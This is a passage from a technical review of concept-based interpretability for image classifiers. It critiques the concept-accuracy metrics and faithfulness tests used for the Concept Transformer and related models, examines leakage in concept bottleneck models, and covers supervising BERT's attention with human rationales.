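where z_q is the original patch vector, m is the information gathered from the grids, and norm rescales the result. The vector I is learned and starts at 0.01, so at first the extra features have almost no effect. The number ψ, which the researchers tune instead of λ, is 1 for CUB and 0.5 for both Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2) and the kidney scans.

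The concept loss has weight λ = 1 and, in the printed formula, applies only to the spatial map. The single-scale head leaves out the second and third steps but trains on the same concept labels, so comparing the two heads measures the effect of the extra features. The paper reports no concept accuracy without concept supervision (λ = 0), so the effect of supervision can't be measured.

The paper leaves unclear whether the concept keys depend on the test image's labels, so the code is worth checking. The formulas compute the keys from "Human-annotated Concepts" and list these among the inputs at test time. But the paper also describes the concepts as one-hot, which suggests a fixed vector for each concept, as in the Concept Transformer. If the code instead supplied the test image's labels, the head would compute its attention from the same labels used to evaluate it, and the measurements below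 would mean little.

### Concept accuracy on birds, animals and kidneys

For CUB and AWA2, the measure is the pixel true-positive rate, the percentage of labelled concept pixels that the attention map recovers. For the kidney scans, it is pixel accuracy, the percentage of all pixels that the map classifies correctly, including background. The ranges are standard deviations over three seeds.

| Dataset and measure | Image network | Single-scale head (%) | Multi-scale head (%) | Gain (points) |
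|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, true-positive rate | ViT-Base | 82.25 ± 0.3 | 83.93 ± 0.2 | 1.7 |
| | ViT-Large | 83.55 ± 1.1 | 87.21 ± 0.9 | 3.7 |
| | Swin | 82.28 ± 0.8 | 83.41 ± 1.3 | 1.1 |
| AWA2, true-positive rate | ViT-Base | 64.02 ± 0.5 | 64.11 ± 1.2 | 0.1 |
| | ViT-Large | 68.04 ± 1.4 | 73.12 ± 0.3 | 5.1 |
| | Swin | 67.84 ± 0.7 | 69.66 ± 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Kidney scans, pixel accuracy | ViT-Base | 91.89 ± 2.4 | 92.33 ± 0.8 | 0.4 |
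| | ViT-Large | 94.33 ± 2.0 | 95.84 ± 1.9 | 1.5 |
| | Swin | 92.81 ± 1.8 | 93.02 ± 1.3 | 0.2 |

*ASCENT-ViT* reports gains of about 4, 5 and 1.5 points, and says the kidney gain holds across all architectures. Only ViT-Large shows gains that large. ViT-Large's gains on CUB and AWA2 are probably real, since they are several times larger than the variation between seeds. The kidney gains are all smaller than the single-scale head's standard deviation, so they could be noise.

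Higher concept accuracy brought little improvement on the main task. With ViT-Large on AWA2, the true-positive rate rose by 5.1 points while accuracy at naming the animal went from 63.6% to 63.7%. On CUB, accuracy rose by about one point.

The evidence for global concepts is weaker. According to the main text, the multi-scale head makes fewer concept errors on aPY, but according to the appendix, the two heads are on par there. At ψ = 1, their squared errors were 0.088 and 0.089.

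### What the measures leave out

A true-positive rate counts only the pixels that people labelled with the concept, so attention that spills over the rest of the image costs nothing. Suppose a wing covers 12 of an image's 196 patches. Four possible maps would score as follows:

| Map | True-positive rate | Share of marked patches on the wing | Intersection over union | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
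| Marks 10 wing patches and 2 others | 83% | 83% | 71% | 98% |
| Marks 10 wing patches and 90 others | 83% | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| Marks every patch | 100% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Marks nothing | 0% | – | 0% | 94% |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of patches that are both marked and on the wing, divided by the number that are at least one of these. It is the only measure in the table that is defined for all four maps and gives a high score to the first one alone. The true-positive rate gives the first two maps the same score, and gives a higher score to a map that marks every patch.

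A true-positive rate also depends on how much attention a pixel needs before it counts as marked. *ASCENT-ViT* doesn't state a threshold. Attention spread evenly over 95 spatial concepts gives each about 0.0105, so a threshold of 0.01 would mark every pixel for every concept and produce a perfect true-positive rate. According to the appendix, the background suppression method from Rigotti and colleagues marks a few background pixels as important. These pixels don't count as errors in the reported rates.

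Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a map that marks nothing gets 94% in the example. The kidney results, between 92% and 96%, are hard to interpret without knowing how much of each scan is background. In one scan with a small cyst, the multi-scale head reached 91.2% and the single-scale head 88.4%. The paper's image shows that the single-scale head missed part of the cyst. The average over the test set would be more informative with the IoU for cysts alone.

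*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of labelling several objects in one photograph, and its results show how misleading accuracy can be. The raw attention of Flux, an image generator, had a higher accuracy than TextSpan, a method based on the image-text model CLIP (79.5% against 73.8%), but a lower mean IoU (27.0% against 38.1%). Another method, DAAM, had an accuracy of 62.9% and a mean IoU of 11.0%.

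The labels also limit what the scores can show. CUB marks body parts with points rather than outlines, so a high score there shows that attention reaches the right spot, but not that it covers the right area. On AWA2, a true-positive rate of 73% measures agreement with the Segment Anything Model's outlines, and the paper doesn't mention anyone checking them. If that model tends to leave out the tips of tails, a head that correctly marks the whole tail doesn't get a higher true-positive rate for including the tip.

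For image captions, Liu and colleagues measured the share of attention that falls inside the correct box. This measure would catch most of the spillover and needs no threshold, and evenly spread attention gives a natural baseline score. Reporting this share alongside the true-positive rate would make the CUB results much easier to judge.

### Right group, wrong concept

Some of these problems disappear when each image has exactly one correct concept and there is no outline to match, as in Hong and colleagues' CIFAR100 experiment. The fine classes serve as concepts there, and each of the 20 groups contains five of them.

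The Concept Transformer predicted the correct group for 92.1% of test images, but the concept that received the most attention was the correct fine class for only 73.3 ± 2.9%. For at least 18.8% of images, it therefore predicted the right group while putting the most attention on a wrong concept. Its successor, the Concept-Centric Transformer, scored 93.0% and 83.4% on the same two measures, so its figure is at least 9.6%.

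The attention still contains a lot of information about the fine class. A network that identified the group as accurately as the Concept Transformer does, then picked one of the group's five classes at random, would get the fine class right only about 18% of the time.

In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the Concept Transformer correctly classified a photograph of a boy as "people" but gave the most attention to the concept "baby". In another, it mistook a shark for a ray, which belongs to the same group. Mistakes like these don't hurt the task result, because attention to any concept in the group can raise the score for the same answer. Both "baby" and "boy", for example, can support "people".

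Because the head adds up contributions from concepts, the concept "baby" may have produced the answer "people". The map would then be faithful to the model but misdescribe the photograph. Neither a faithfulness check nor a task accuracy check would catch this error.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the Concept Transformer might be predicting the right group from hallucinated concepts rather than sound ones. A simpler explanation is that boys look like babies and sharks look like rays, especially in images only 32 pixels wide. The three methods without a concept head, which use a different image network, also identified the group correctly more often than the fine class, by 9.0 to 13.5 points. The Concept Transformer's gap is larger, so visual similarity may explain much of it but perhaps not all.

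Hong and colleagues show several CUB photographs of Brandt's cormorants that the Concept Transformer misclassified as pelagic cormorants. Its attention favoured attributes that usually accompany a correct classification of a pelagic cormorant. The network may have misidentified the attributes and therefore predicted the wrong species, or it may have predicted the species first and then attended to that species' usual attributes. The CUB labels encourage the latter.

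Researchers could help separate these explanations by measuring concept accuracy across misclassified photographs. For each photograph, they could check whether the attention matches the attributes of the true species or those of the predicted species, counting only attributes on which the two differ. A strong match with the predicted species would suggest that the network often recognises the species first. *ASCENT-ViT* shows three misclassified birds on which the multi-scale head still finds parts such as the nape, wing and tail. But a network can find a wing without identifying its colour, so these examples don't separate the explanations.

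### Attributes that annotators missed

When attention disagrees with the labels, the labels may be wrong. Rigotti and colleagues give the example of a car whose aPY annotation lacks "wheel" and "door", which suggests that attention can find correct attributes that annotators overlooked. This is plausible because most other cars in the training set probably have the label "wheel", so the network can still learn what wheels look like despite a few omissions.

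Single examples are weak evidence that attention finds attributes the annotators missed, because some will turn up by chance. Suppose annotators recorded 20 of the 64 attributes for an object and missed 4 that are visible. If attention fell on one of the 44 unrecorded attributes at random, it would land on a missed one 9% of the time. Over 1,000 objects, that would give a researcher about 90 apparent discoveries to choose from.

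In the car example, the network could also recognise the car and then attend to the concepts cars usually have, such as wheels and doors, without detecting them in the image. One could test this with photographs of cars whose wheels are hidden. If the network detects wheels, its attention to "wheel" should fall in these photographs, even though the object is still clearly a car.

A fair test of the claim would randomly sample cases where attention and the labels disagree, then ask people whether the attribute is visible, without telling them whether it came from the attention map or the labels. The test could then compare how often attention finds visible attributes that the labels missed with how often a map that gives each object its class's typical attributes does so. If attention did clearly better, some of its measured concept errors would be errors in the labels, and the reported concept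 accuracies would be too low.

Helbling and colleagues make a similar claim about outlines, that their maps are sometimes better than the official annotation. In their example, a dog, the two differ over the area between the ears and the body. They also use the dog to show that the correct outline can be ambiguous, which is a reason not to expect perfect agreement from any method.

### Maps learned without location labels

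Location labels may not be worth collecting if networks produce good concept maps without being shown where the concepts are. Three recent methods test this with different amounts of information about the concepts.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used no concept labels in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*. In their model, BotCL, each concept has a learned vector that attends to places in the image, and the classifier receives only how strongly each concept is present. Attention doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, so an absent concept can have attention near zero everywhere. Extra losses encourage images of the same class to activate the same concepts, and each concept to look similar across images and different from other concepts.

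BotCL was tested on artificial images in which combinations of five shapes determine the class and ten other shapes are distractions. *Completeness* is how reliably a concept covers its best-matching shape, and *purity* is how far it avoids the other shapes. With 15 concepts, BotCL scored 0.925 for completeness and 0.744 for purity. With only 5 concepts, one for each relevant shape, the scores fell to 0.618 and 0.453. A concept often covered several shapes, and any overlap counted as covering, so these scores are weak evidence of how closely attention follows a shape's outline.

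The maps that Hong and colleagues trained without concept labels show the same mixing on real photographs. One concept responded to beaks, eyes and tails, and another separated birds from complex backgrounds. Such maps can be consistent without matching any property listed in a bird guide.

Helbling and colleagues needed no new training because they used Flux, which generates images from text and so already links words to visual content. Their method adds words such as "dog" and "sky" to the network's attention layers, where the words gather information from the image without changing it. It then compares the resulting word vectors with the patch vectors and uses a softmax to divide each patch among the words.

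On ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 images that mostly show one central object, these comparisons gave a mean IoU of 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for Flux's raw attention weights. But DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels or text, reached 69.4% on the same images with its ordinary attention map. A high score on this test therefore depends more on finding the main object than on identifying it. When a photograph contained several kinds of object and the method had to tell them apart, its mean IoU was 51.4%.

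*ViConEx-Med* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) has the setting closest to that of the Concept Transformer. It trains a network on medical images labelled only for whether each concept is present, such as a blue-gray area in a skin lesion. Each concept has its own vector that attends to image patches. The final map combines this attention with a separate score for each patch, then spreads the result between patches that attend to each other.

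The overlap metric is the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It gives partial matches a higher score than IoU does. On a single map, a Dice score of 79.5% corresponds to an IoU of about 66%.

| Study | Concept information in training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | none | artificial shapes | completeness 0.925, purity 0.744 |
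| Helbling and colleagues | text paired with images | one main object | mean IoU 71.0% |
| Helbling and colleagues | text paired with images | several kinds of object | mean IoU 51.4% |
| Patrício and colleagues | whether each concept is present | five sets of skin images | Dice 65.1–79.5% |
| Patrício and colleagues | whether each concept is present | retinal images | Dice 40.2% |

Patrício and colleagues also tested a model guided by segmentation masks, which do contain locations. Their full model had a higher Dice score on all six datasets, by 1.3 to 6.5 points. But the mask-guided model was much worse at detecting concepts on most of the datasets. On one set of skin images, its concept accuracy was 45%, compared with 85% for the full model. The full model may have scored higher on Dice because it was a better network, despite lacking location labels, so the result doesn't show that masks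 are useless.

The maps were also less precise than the skin results suggest. Averaged over all datasets, the strongest point of the map fell inside the labelled area only 53% of the time, even though the test included only concepts the model had predicted correctly. Colours such as light brown can cover much of a lesion, so a map of the whole lesion may overlap well with them. Small signs of eye disease are harder to locate, which probably explains the low score on retinal images.

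Attention maps can therefore match named concepts fairly well without location labels. For large objects and regions, it can be enough to use presence labels, which mark only which concepts are in an image, or a network that already links words to images. It's less clear that these are enough for a part like a hooked bill, which is small and always appears next to the same other parts. If every bird with a hooked bill also had a dark eye, a network trained only on presence labels could attend to the eye instead of the bill. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* used CUB's body-part points to improve where attention went for parts of this kind.

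Testing directly whether attention matches the labelled concepts would require training one network three times: with concept locations, with presence labels only, and with no concept labels. The next step would be to measure the IoU between each version's attention and the same human-drawn outlines. None of these studies makes that comparison for a Concept Transformer.

### What people see in the maps

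Agreement with a target map only indirectly measures whether a person can interpret the attention. Wang and colleagues tested this directly on Amazon Mechanical Turk by showing participants images with the attention for one concept and asking them to pick the phrases that best described the highlighted areas, or "None of them". They recruited 30 participants per concept for CUB, and included areas marked by the researchers and random scribbles for comparison.

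| Measure on CUB | Researchers' markings | BotCL's maps | Random scribbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that found a consistent element | 0.949 | 0.874 | 0.212 |
| Share of participant pairs whose responses matched exactly | 0.595 | 0.530 | 0.198 |
| Similarity of responses between concepts (lower is better) | 0.512 | 0.549 | 0.574 |

People found BotCL's maps nearly as easy to describe as the researchers' markings, but had more trouble telling its concepts apart. BotCL's score for distinguishing concepts is only about 40% of the way from the score for random scribbles to the score for the researchers' markings, so several of its concepts probably highlight the same parts of the bird. Even for the researchers' markings, two participants gave matching descriptions only 60% of the time, which limits the agreement any map could achieve.

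These ratings are of maps learned without concept labels. The papers on the Concept Transformer, the Concept-Centric Transformer and the multi-scale head report no such ratings for their supervised maps. This is a notable gap because the concept loss is meant to make attention readable to people.

A study of supervised maps could also be stricter, because their columns have names. Participants could see the attention map for "black wing" without its name and choose from a list that includes "black wing", "brown wing" and "black back". If they usually chose "black wing", the column would be readable in the way a bird expert needs. If they chose "brown wing" just as often, the map would show where the wing is but not which property the column represents. The true-positive rate could be high in either case.

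## Whether predictions depend on the attended concepts

An attention map can closely match the human annotations while the prediction depends on other information in the attention weights. Researchers check for this by changing the image or the attention and measuring how the class scores change. In the Concept Transformer, the valid part of Proposition 1 guarantees that each concept's attention affects the scores in a known way. It does not establish which weights determine actual predictions, or whether they do so because of the concepts they are named after.

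### Adding patches in order of attention

Rigotti and colleagues revealed photographs from CUB to the network one patch at a time, either ranked by the highest attention weight each patch gave to any concept or in random order. The chance of recognising the bird reached half its maximum after 34 patches in attention order and 60 in random order. They treat this difference as a measure of faithfulness.

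Random order is a weak comparison because many patches show only background. Sixty random patches out of 196 reveal about 31% of the bird on average. If the bird covers 70 patches, an order that adds bird patches first, in no particular sequence, reveals the same amount after about 21. If recognition depended only on how much of the bird is visible, this order would do better than the attention ranking without using concept information, and the same would hold for any bird that covers less than 57% of the image. The assumption is crude, since a head probably helps more than a belly, but the calculation shows that finding the bird could be enough to explain the result. Researchers could test such an order with CUB's boxes around the birds, and could also rank patches by the attention of a network trained at λ = 0.

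The test also doesn't show whether the concepts match their names. The ranking uses only the largest weight in each patch's row, regardless of which concept it belongs to, so shuffling the names of all the spatial concepts wouldn't change the result. A network whose "black wing" weights are highest on tails could therefore score just as well.

The largest weight is also an odd measure of a patch's importance. Because a patch's attention weights sum to 1, the largest one measures how concentrated its attention is. A bill patch that divides its attention evenly over five correct concepts has a largest weight of 0.2, so it ranks below a patch of sky with a weight of 0.3 on one concept. A better ranking would multiply each attention weight by the concept's contribution to the predicted class.

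### A cardinal painted blue

In one example that does involve named concepts, Rigotti and colleagues changed the colour of a cardinal in a photograph from red to blue. Attention moved from "red forehead" to "blue forehead", among other changes, and the model then classified the bird as an indigo bunting, a blue species.

This is the result we would hope to see, but it comes from a single photograph that the researchers chose. An ordinary classifier that doesn't use concepts might also mistake a blue cardinal for an indigo bunting.

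A more informative analysis would use the additive head to measure how much of the change in prediction the colour concepts explain. With one attention head, researchers could multiply the change in average attention to each colour concept by the difference between that concept's numbers for indigo bunting and cardinal, then add up the products.

Recolouring a bird in a photograph doesn't change the shape of its bill, so attention to bill shape should barely change. If it changes a lot, the column probably responds to colour or to the species as a whole. Researchers could repeat this on hundreds of photographs, recolouring one part at a time, and measure how often attention changes only for the matching concepts.

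### Reversed colours and decoy patches

In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) ran a larger experiment of this kind, altering whole sets of handwritten digits. In the colour test, every digit class has its own colour during training, and the test images reverse the colours. In the decoy test, a grey patch at the edge of the image indicates the digit during training. A network that relies on the colour or the patch should fail on the test images.

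Yang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, and supervised its *class activation maps*. These maps show where the evidence for a class lies by weighting the network's features at each location by their importance for that class. The targets were outlines of the digit that WeCLIP+, a vision-language model, produced when given the prompt "digit". The loss was the KL divergence between the map for the correct class and the outline, both rescaled to sum to 1.

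The table compares the result with those of an unsupervised network and three methods that rely on human annotations or concept examples. The ranges are standard deviations over five seeds.

| Training method | Test accuracy, reversed colours (%) | Test accuracy, decoys (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision of the map | 0.1 | 52.8 |
| Penalty on gradients at irrelevant pixels (RRR) | 0.1 | 99.0 |
| Penalty on explanations that conflict with expert knowledge (CDEP) | 31.0 | 97.2 |
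| Fine-tuning with example images of concepts | 50.9 | 98.9 |
| Machine-made masks (Yang and colleagues) | 64.88 ± 2.85 | 96.19 ± 0.35 |

This is good evidence that supervising a network's attention can change what its predictions depend on. The digits are the same in training and testing, so the large gains must come from relying less on the shortcut. The decoy result has a simple explanation, since the grey patch lies outside the digit and any evidence found there raises the loss.

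The colour result is more surprising. A mask of a coloured digit includes the colour, so a network could attend to the digit and still rely on its colour. This is presumably why Yang and colleagues reduced the masks in this test to a thin band along the digit's edge, to favour shape. The network still got 35% of the test images wrong.

They trained for 30 epochs, using only the map loss for the first 11 epochs on the colours and the first 13 on the decoys. They then added the classification loss and set λ to 160 for the colours and 8 for the decoys. Each later epoch raised λ by a tenth of its starting value, so it ended near 450 for the colours and 21 for the decoys. The best starting value differed by a factor of 20 between two versions of the same digits, with the same network and loss.

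Yang and colleagues chose these settings by maximising validation accuracy multiplied by one minus the map loss. This rule is flawed because the map loss is a KL divergence, which can exceed 1. The product is then negative, and higher accuracy lowers the score. They acknowledge that the score can be negative and use it only to rank settings, but the change of sign affects that ranking. The chosen settings scored only about 0.1, so either the maps still fitted their targets poorly or validation accuracy was low.

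The method differs from the Concept Transformer's, which limits how far its results carry over. A class activation map includes each feature's effect on the class, so a penalty on it directly constrains where the evidence for that class comes from, whereas the concept loss constrains only the attention weights. The machine-made masks also contain a single concept, "digit", so they provide supervision on location but not on the difference between a black wing and a brown one. The method also used some human knowledge, since the background prompts for the decoy test included "corner patch". A comparable test for the Concept Transformer would train it on images of birds whose backgrounds predict the species, then swap the backgrounds.

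### Correcting concepts at test time

One can change the concepts instead of the image and see whether the answer improves. *ASCENT-ViT* reports such interventions on misclassified images of birds, animals and digits. People correct the concepts, and the result is the share of these images that the model then classifies correctly.

The comparison includes a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts a score for each concept and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The multi-scale head corrected the most errors, followed by the concept bottleneck model and then the single-scale head, which is modelled on the Concept Transformer. An additive head therefore doesn't guarantee that correcting a concept will correct the answer.

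The ranking is hard to interpret because the models make different errors before any intervention. In the paper's main results on CUB with ViT-Large, the concept bottleneck model misclassifies 19.0% of test images, the single-scale head 13.7% and the multi-scale head 12.7%. The bottleneck model's errors may include easier images that the other two already classify correctly. The measure also ignores images that were classified correctly before the intervention, though the intervention could make some of those predictions wrong.

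The interventions covered only global concepts, and Hong and colleagues classed just 13 of 108 CUB concepts as global. If the spatial head strongly favours the wrong species, correcting a few global concepts may not be enough to change the prediction.

The result of correcting attention weights can also depend on whether people rescale the remaining weights afterward, which *ASCENT-ViT* doesn't specify. A more basic problem is that the network may have learned to use the exact sizes of its weights, which a correction overwrites.

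### How small differences in attention carry the class

Take two equally common species that both have the labels "perching-like shape" and "black primary colour". For a global head with rescaled labels, the target for both is ½ on each concept. Suppose the trained head gives these weights:

| | Attention to shape | Attention to colour | Squared error | Log-odds for species A | Probability of species A |
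|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of A | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.0018 | 3 | 95% |
| Photograph of B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.0018 | −3 | 5% |
| Human labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Here the shape concept's number is 50 higher for A than for B, and the colour concept's number is 50 lower. The log-odds for the photograph of A are therefore 50 × 0.53 − 50 × 0.47 = 3.

The squared error is about 1/33 of the lowest concept error that Rigotti and colleagues report on aPY. The two birds have the same concept labels, and their heat maps would look nearly identical, yet the head tells them apart with 95% confidence. The small differences between weights leak information about species, though they have nothing to do with shape or colour. If a person corrects the weights to match the labels, the prediction becomes no better than chance.

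The concept loss does little to prevent leakage. Compared with using the exact labels, leakage lowers the log loss by 0.64 and raises the concept loss by 0.0018, so even at λ = 100 the penalty is only 0.18. The network can also halve the differences in attention and double the numbers they multiply, which leaves every prediction the same and cuts the squared error by a factor of four. A larger λ therefore reduces leakage in the attention weights but not necessarily its effect on the answer. In practice, weight decay and limited training time restrict this rescaling.

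### Measuring leakage

Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it with *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let c_i be the human label for concept i, ĉ_i the model's score for it and y the class. Their concepts-task leakage is

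$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where I is mutual information and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing anything. The measure is positive when the score reveals more about the class than the label does. In the two-species example, the labels reveal nothing and the attention reveals everything, so each concept has the maximum leakage of 1. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much the scores reveal about one another with how much the labels do.

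Parisini and colleagues then paired bottleneck models that had nearly the same concept accuracy but different leakage. For each model, they computed an intervention gap. This is the accuracy of a separate classifier trained on the true concepts, minus the model's accuracy after its scores are replaced with the true concepts.

| Synthetic dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Intervention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
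| TabularToy | probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.000 |
| | unbounded scores, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | unbounded scores, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.000 |
| | unbounded scores, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

In the last pair, both models classify every concept and every object correctly, but one drops to about 33% accuracy when it receives the true concepts. A model can therefore predict concepts accurately even if its classifier barely uses their intended meaning.

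Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the intervention gap ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on one version of 3dshapes. On CUB it was 0.72. Raising λ reduced leakage, but only down to a minimum above zero. At λ of about 10 and higher, the models often learned the task poorly or leaked more. (Their concept loss isn't a squared error on attention, so the value 10 doesn't carry over to the Concept Transformer.)

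They also found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts, and in 7 of 9 when a linear classifier had to learn a task that wasn't linear in the concepts. It would be reasonable to expect similar leakage in the Concept Transformer, because its scores are linear in its average attention and a list of 108 bird attributes can leave out features that distinguish species. However, these experiments didn't include attention heads.

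Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together. They define leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c),$$

which is how much the scores reveal about the class to someone who already knows every label. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the labels and another on the labels plus the scores, and compare their log losses. On synthetic data with 30 known levels of leakage, the estimates mostly followed the true trend. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable classifier, whereas random forests often gave impossible negative values. In a preliminary experiment with bottleneck models trained on synthetic data, leakage fell as λ rose.

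Both definitions would work with average attention in place of ĉ, with some adjustments. Attention weights sum to 1, so with two concepts each weight fully determines the other, and the interconcept measure could then include leakage that comes only from the softmax. The measure from Makonnen and colleagues is zero by definition in the common version of CUB where every species has its own fixed set of concept labels, because the labels already determine the species and the scores can't add information about it. The measure stays at zero even if the network recognises the species first and fills in the concepts afterwards. The measure from Parisini and colleagues can still detect this, because no single attribute determines the species.

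Leakage is extreme when a bottleneck is entirely linear. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) obtained more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes using random strings of letters as concepts, and again using terms from Roman law. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the classifier's predictions need not depend on what the concepts between them mean. Adding a nonlinear layer to the concept encoder removes this exact equivalence. The Concept Transformer already has a softmax at that point, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, although the softmax is approximately linear when attention is nearly uniform.

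### The case for keeping some leakage

Not everyone thinks researchers should eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If a model may use only the listed concepts, it loses accuracy, and few people will want to use it. The proposal is to aim for *benign leakage*, in which each concept's representation splits into a part for the concept and a residual part for everything else. Two conditions must hold, at least approximately:

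- **Sufficiency:** the residual parts contain all the information about the class that the image has and the concept labels lack.
- **Localisation:** what a concept tells us about the class is found in its own part, which is the part that an intervention changes.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga computes the task loss a second time, with the true label in place of every concept score, and adds the result to the training loss. The classifier then has to make good use of correct concepts.

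The main experiment compared two models on CUB, using only 22 of its 112 attributes as concepts. The leaky model had 500 extra unlabelled units beside the 22 concepts and was trained with the additional loss. The strict model was a bottleneck whose classifier was trained only on true concept labels. The leaky model reached 73.3% accuracy and the strict one 47.6%. Their concept scores were almost equally good at ranking images with a concept above images without it (93.7% and 93.9%, where 50% is chance). Correcting concepts also improved the leaky model's accuracy.

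Espinosa Zarlenga then compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, close to the 4.5 shared by two strict models with different random starts. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless. They are less convincing as a defence of the explanations. The 26-point gain in accuracy comes from information that the 22 concepts don't supply, so for many birds the listed concepts leave out something the answer depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but argues that they are still useful. That seems right if the user knows how much is missing. But for someone who needs to be sure that a diagnosis doesn't depend on a hidden shortcut, the strict model may be worth using despite its lower accuracy.

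The defence also depends on an architecture that the Concept Transformer lacks. In the Concept Transformer's global head, all information about the image passes through the attention weights, so correcting all of them removes any leaked information. The additional loss wouldn't help in the two-species example, because there would be no residual part left to tell the birds apart. The Concept-Centric Transformer is closer to what Espinosa Zarlenga has in mind, since its value vectors depend on the image and still carry information about it after the attention is corrected.

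Adding another head whose concepts have no labels would give the Concept Transformer a residual part. The model already combines the class scores of separate heads, so each score would split exactly into a contribution from named concepts and one from unnamed concepts. A user could then see how much of the prediction for each photograph came from the unnamed ones.

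## Experiments on text with human rationales

The published experiments on the Concept Transformer lack two useful controls: training on shuffled labels, and predicting the same labels as an extra task without supervising attention. Researchers have run both controls on text classifiers, with human rationales in place of concept labels. They have also tested whether training attention on rationales makes it more faithful.

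### Words in place of patches

In these experiments, an annotator marks the words that justify a label, and the marks, rescaled to sum to 1, usually serve as the attention target. A 30-word text has a single row of attention, divided among its words, whereas in the Concept Transformer every patch has a row divided among the concepts.

Experiments on text with human rationales can test whether a network learns to match a human target without losing accuracy, and whether its predictions then depend on the words it attends to. They can't test whether attention distinguishes "black wing" from "brown wing", because the rationales only mark words as important for the label.

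Rationales also differ from concept labels because an annotator marks words as reasons for the answer, whereas a concept label only records that a property is present. Agreement with rationales is therefore a more direct measure of plausibility. But most text classifiers lack the Concept Transformer's additive head, so even the valid part of Proposition 1 doesn't apply to them.

### Squared error on BERT's attention

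*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) is the closest test of the squared-error loss. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "the dog is swimming" contradicts "the dog is asleep in bed". The e-SNLI dataset has about 550,000 training pairs, for which annotators highlighted the important words and wrote a short explanation. Stacey and colleagues turned the highlights and the explanation into two target rows, each summing to 1, and averaged them.

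They trained BERT, a pretrained transformer with 12 attention heads in each layer. For each supervised head, the loss compared the classification token's attention in the last layer with the target. They first supervised each head alone to see which benefited most. Supervising the best three worked better than supervising all 12, perhaps because the other heads could keep different roles. They tried λ values from 0.2 to 1.8, and 1.0 worked best.

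They then tested the network on pairs from the same source as the training data and on several datasets that differ from it. The accuracies are averages over 25 seeds.

| Test set | What is different | No supervision (%) | Three heads supervised (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | nothing | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | a model that sees only the hypothesis fails | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
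| MNLI matched | other kinds of text | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MNLI mismatched | other kinds of text | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
| HANS | common grammatical shortcuts fail | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI | people wrote the pairs to be difficult | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

The gains are small, but most are larger on the shifted data than on the original test set, as we would expect if the rationales steered the network away from shortcuts. The HANS gain is less certain because it isn't significant after correction for the number of tests. On ANLI, both networks scored slightly below the one third expected from random guessing among three answers. With DeBERTa, a stronger network, supervision raised SNLI accuracy only from 92.59% to 92.69%, so the benefit may shrink as networks improve.

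Stacey and colleagues also ran the shuffled control, moving the target weights to random words within each sentence. Accuracy fell to 89.50% on SNLI, below the unsupervised network's, and also fell on SNLI-hard and both MNLI sets. This rules out the explanation that supervising attention with any similar weights would help.

Some of the gain may come from moving attention off punctuation and onto content words, so it doesn't show that the network needs the particular words people chose. Nouns make up 46% of the highlighted words, and supervision raised their share of attention from 28.1% to 43.5%, while the share for punctuation fell from 14.2% to 7.7%. Training with a target that marks randomly chosen nouns and verbs in each sentence would separate the effect of attending to content words from the effect of the human choices.

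The loss appears to have affected more than the supervised map, though the evidence is indirect. In the layer below the supervised one, the premise's share of attention rose from 31.1% to 54.8%. Networks trained on this dataset often predict the answer from the hypothesis alone, so greater use of the premise could explain the gain on SNLI-hard.

Supervision also made attention match the rationales better. Thresholding the attention weights to predict the highlighted words gave an F1 score of 69.1% for hypotheses and 56.9% for premises, compared with 49.8% and almost zero without supervision.

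### Why direct supervision failed in another study

Nguyen and colleagues had less success supervising softmax attention directly with human labels, and switched to the overlap loss on sigmoid outputs described earlier. Their classifiers used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, followed by one attention layer. They trained on e-SNLI, on 15,383 social media posts from HateXplain (labelled hateful, offensive or normal) and on restaurant reviews from Yelp-Hat, which has 3,482 reviews in total. They repeated each run three times and varied λ from 0 to 0.1.

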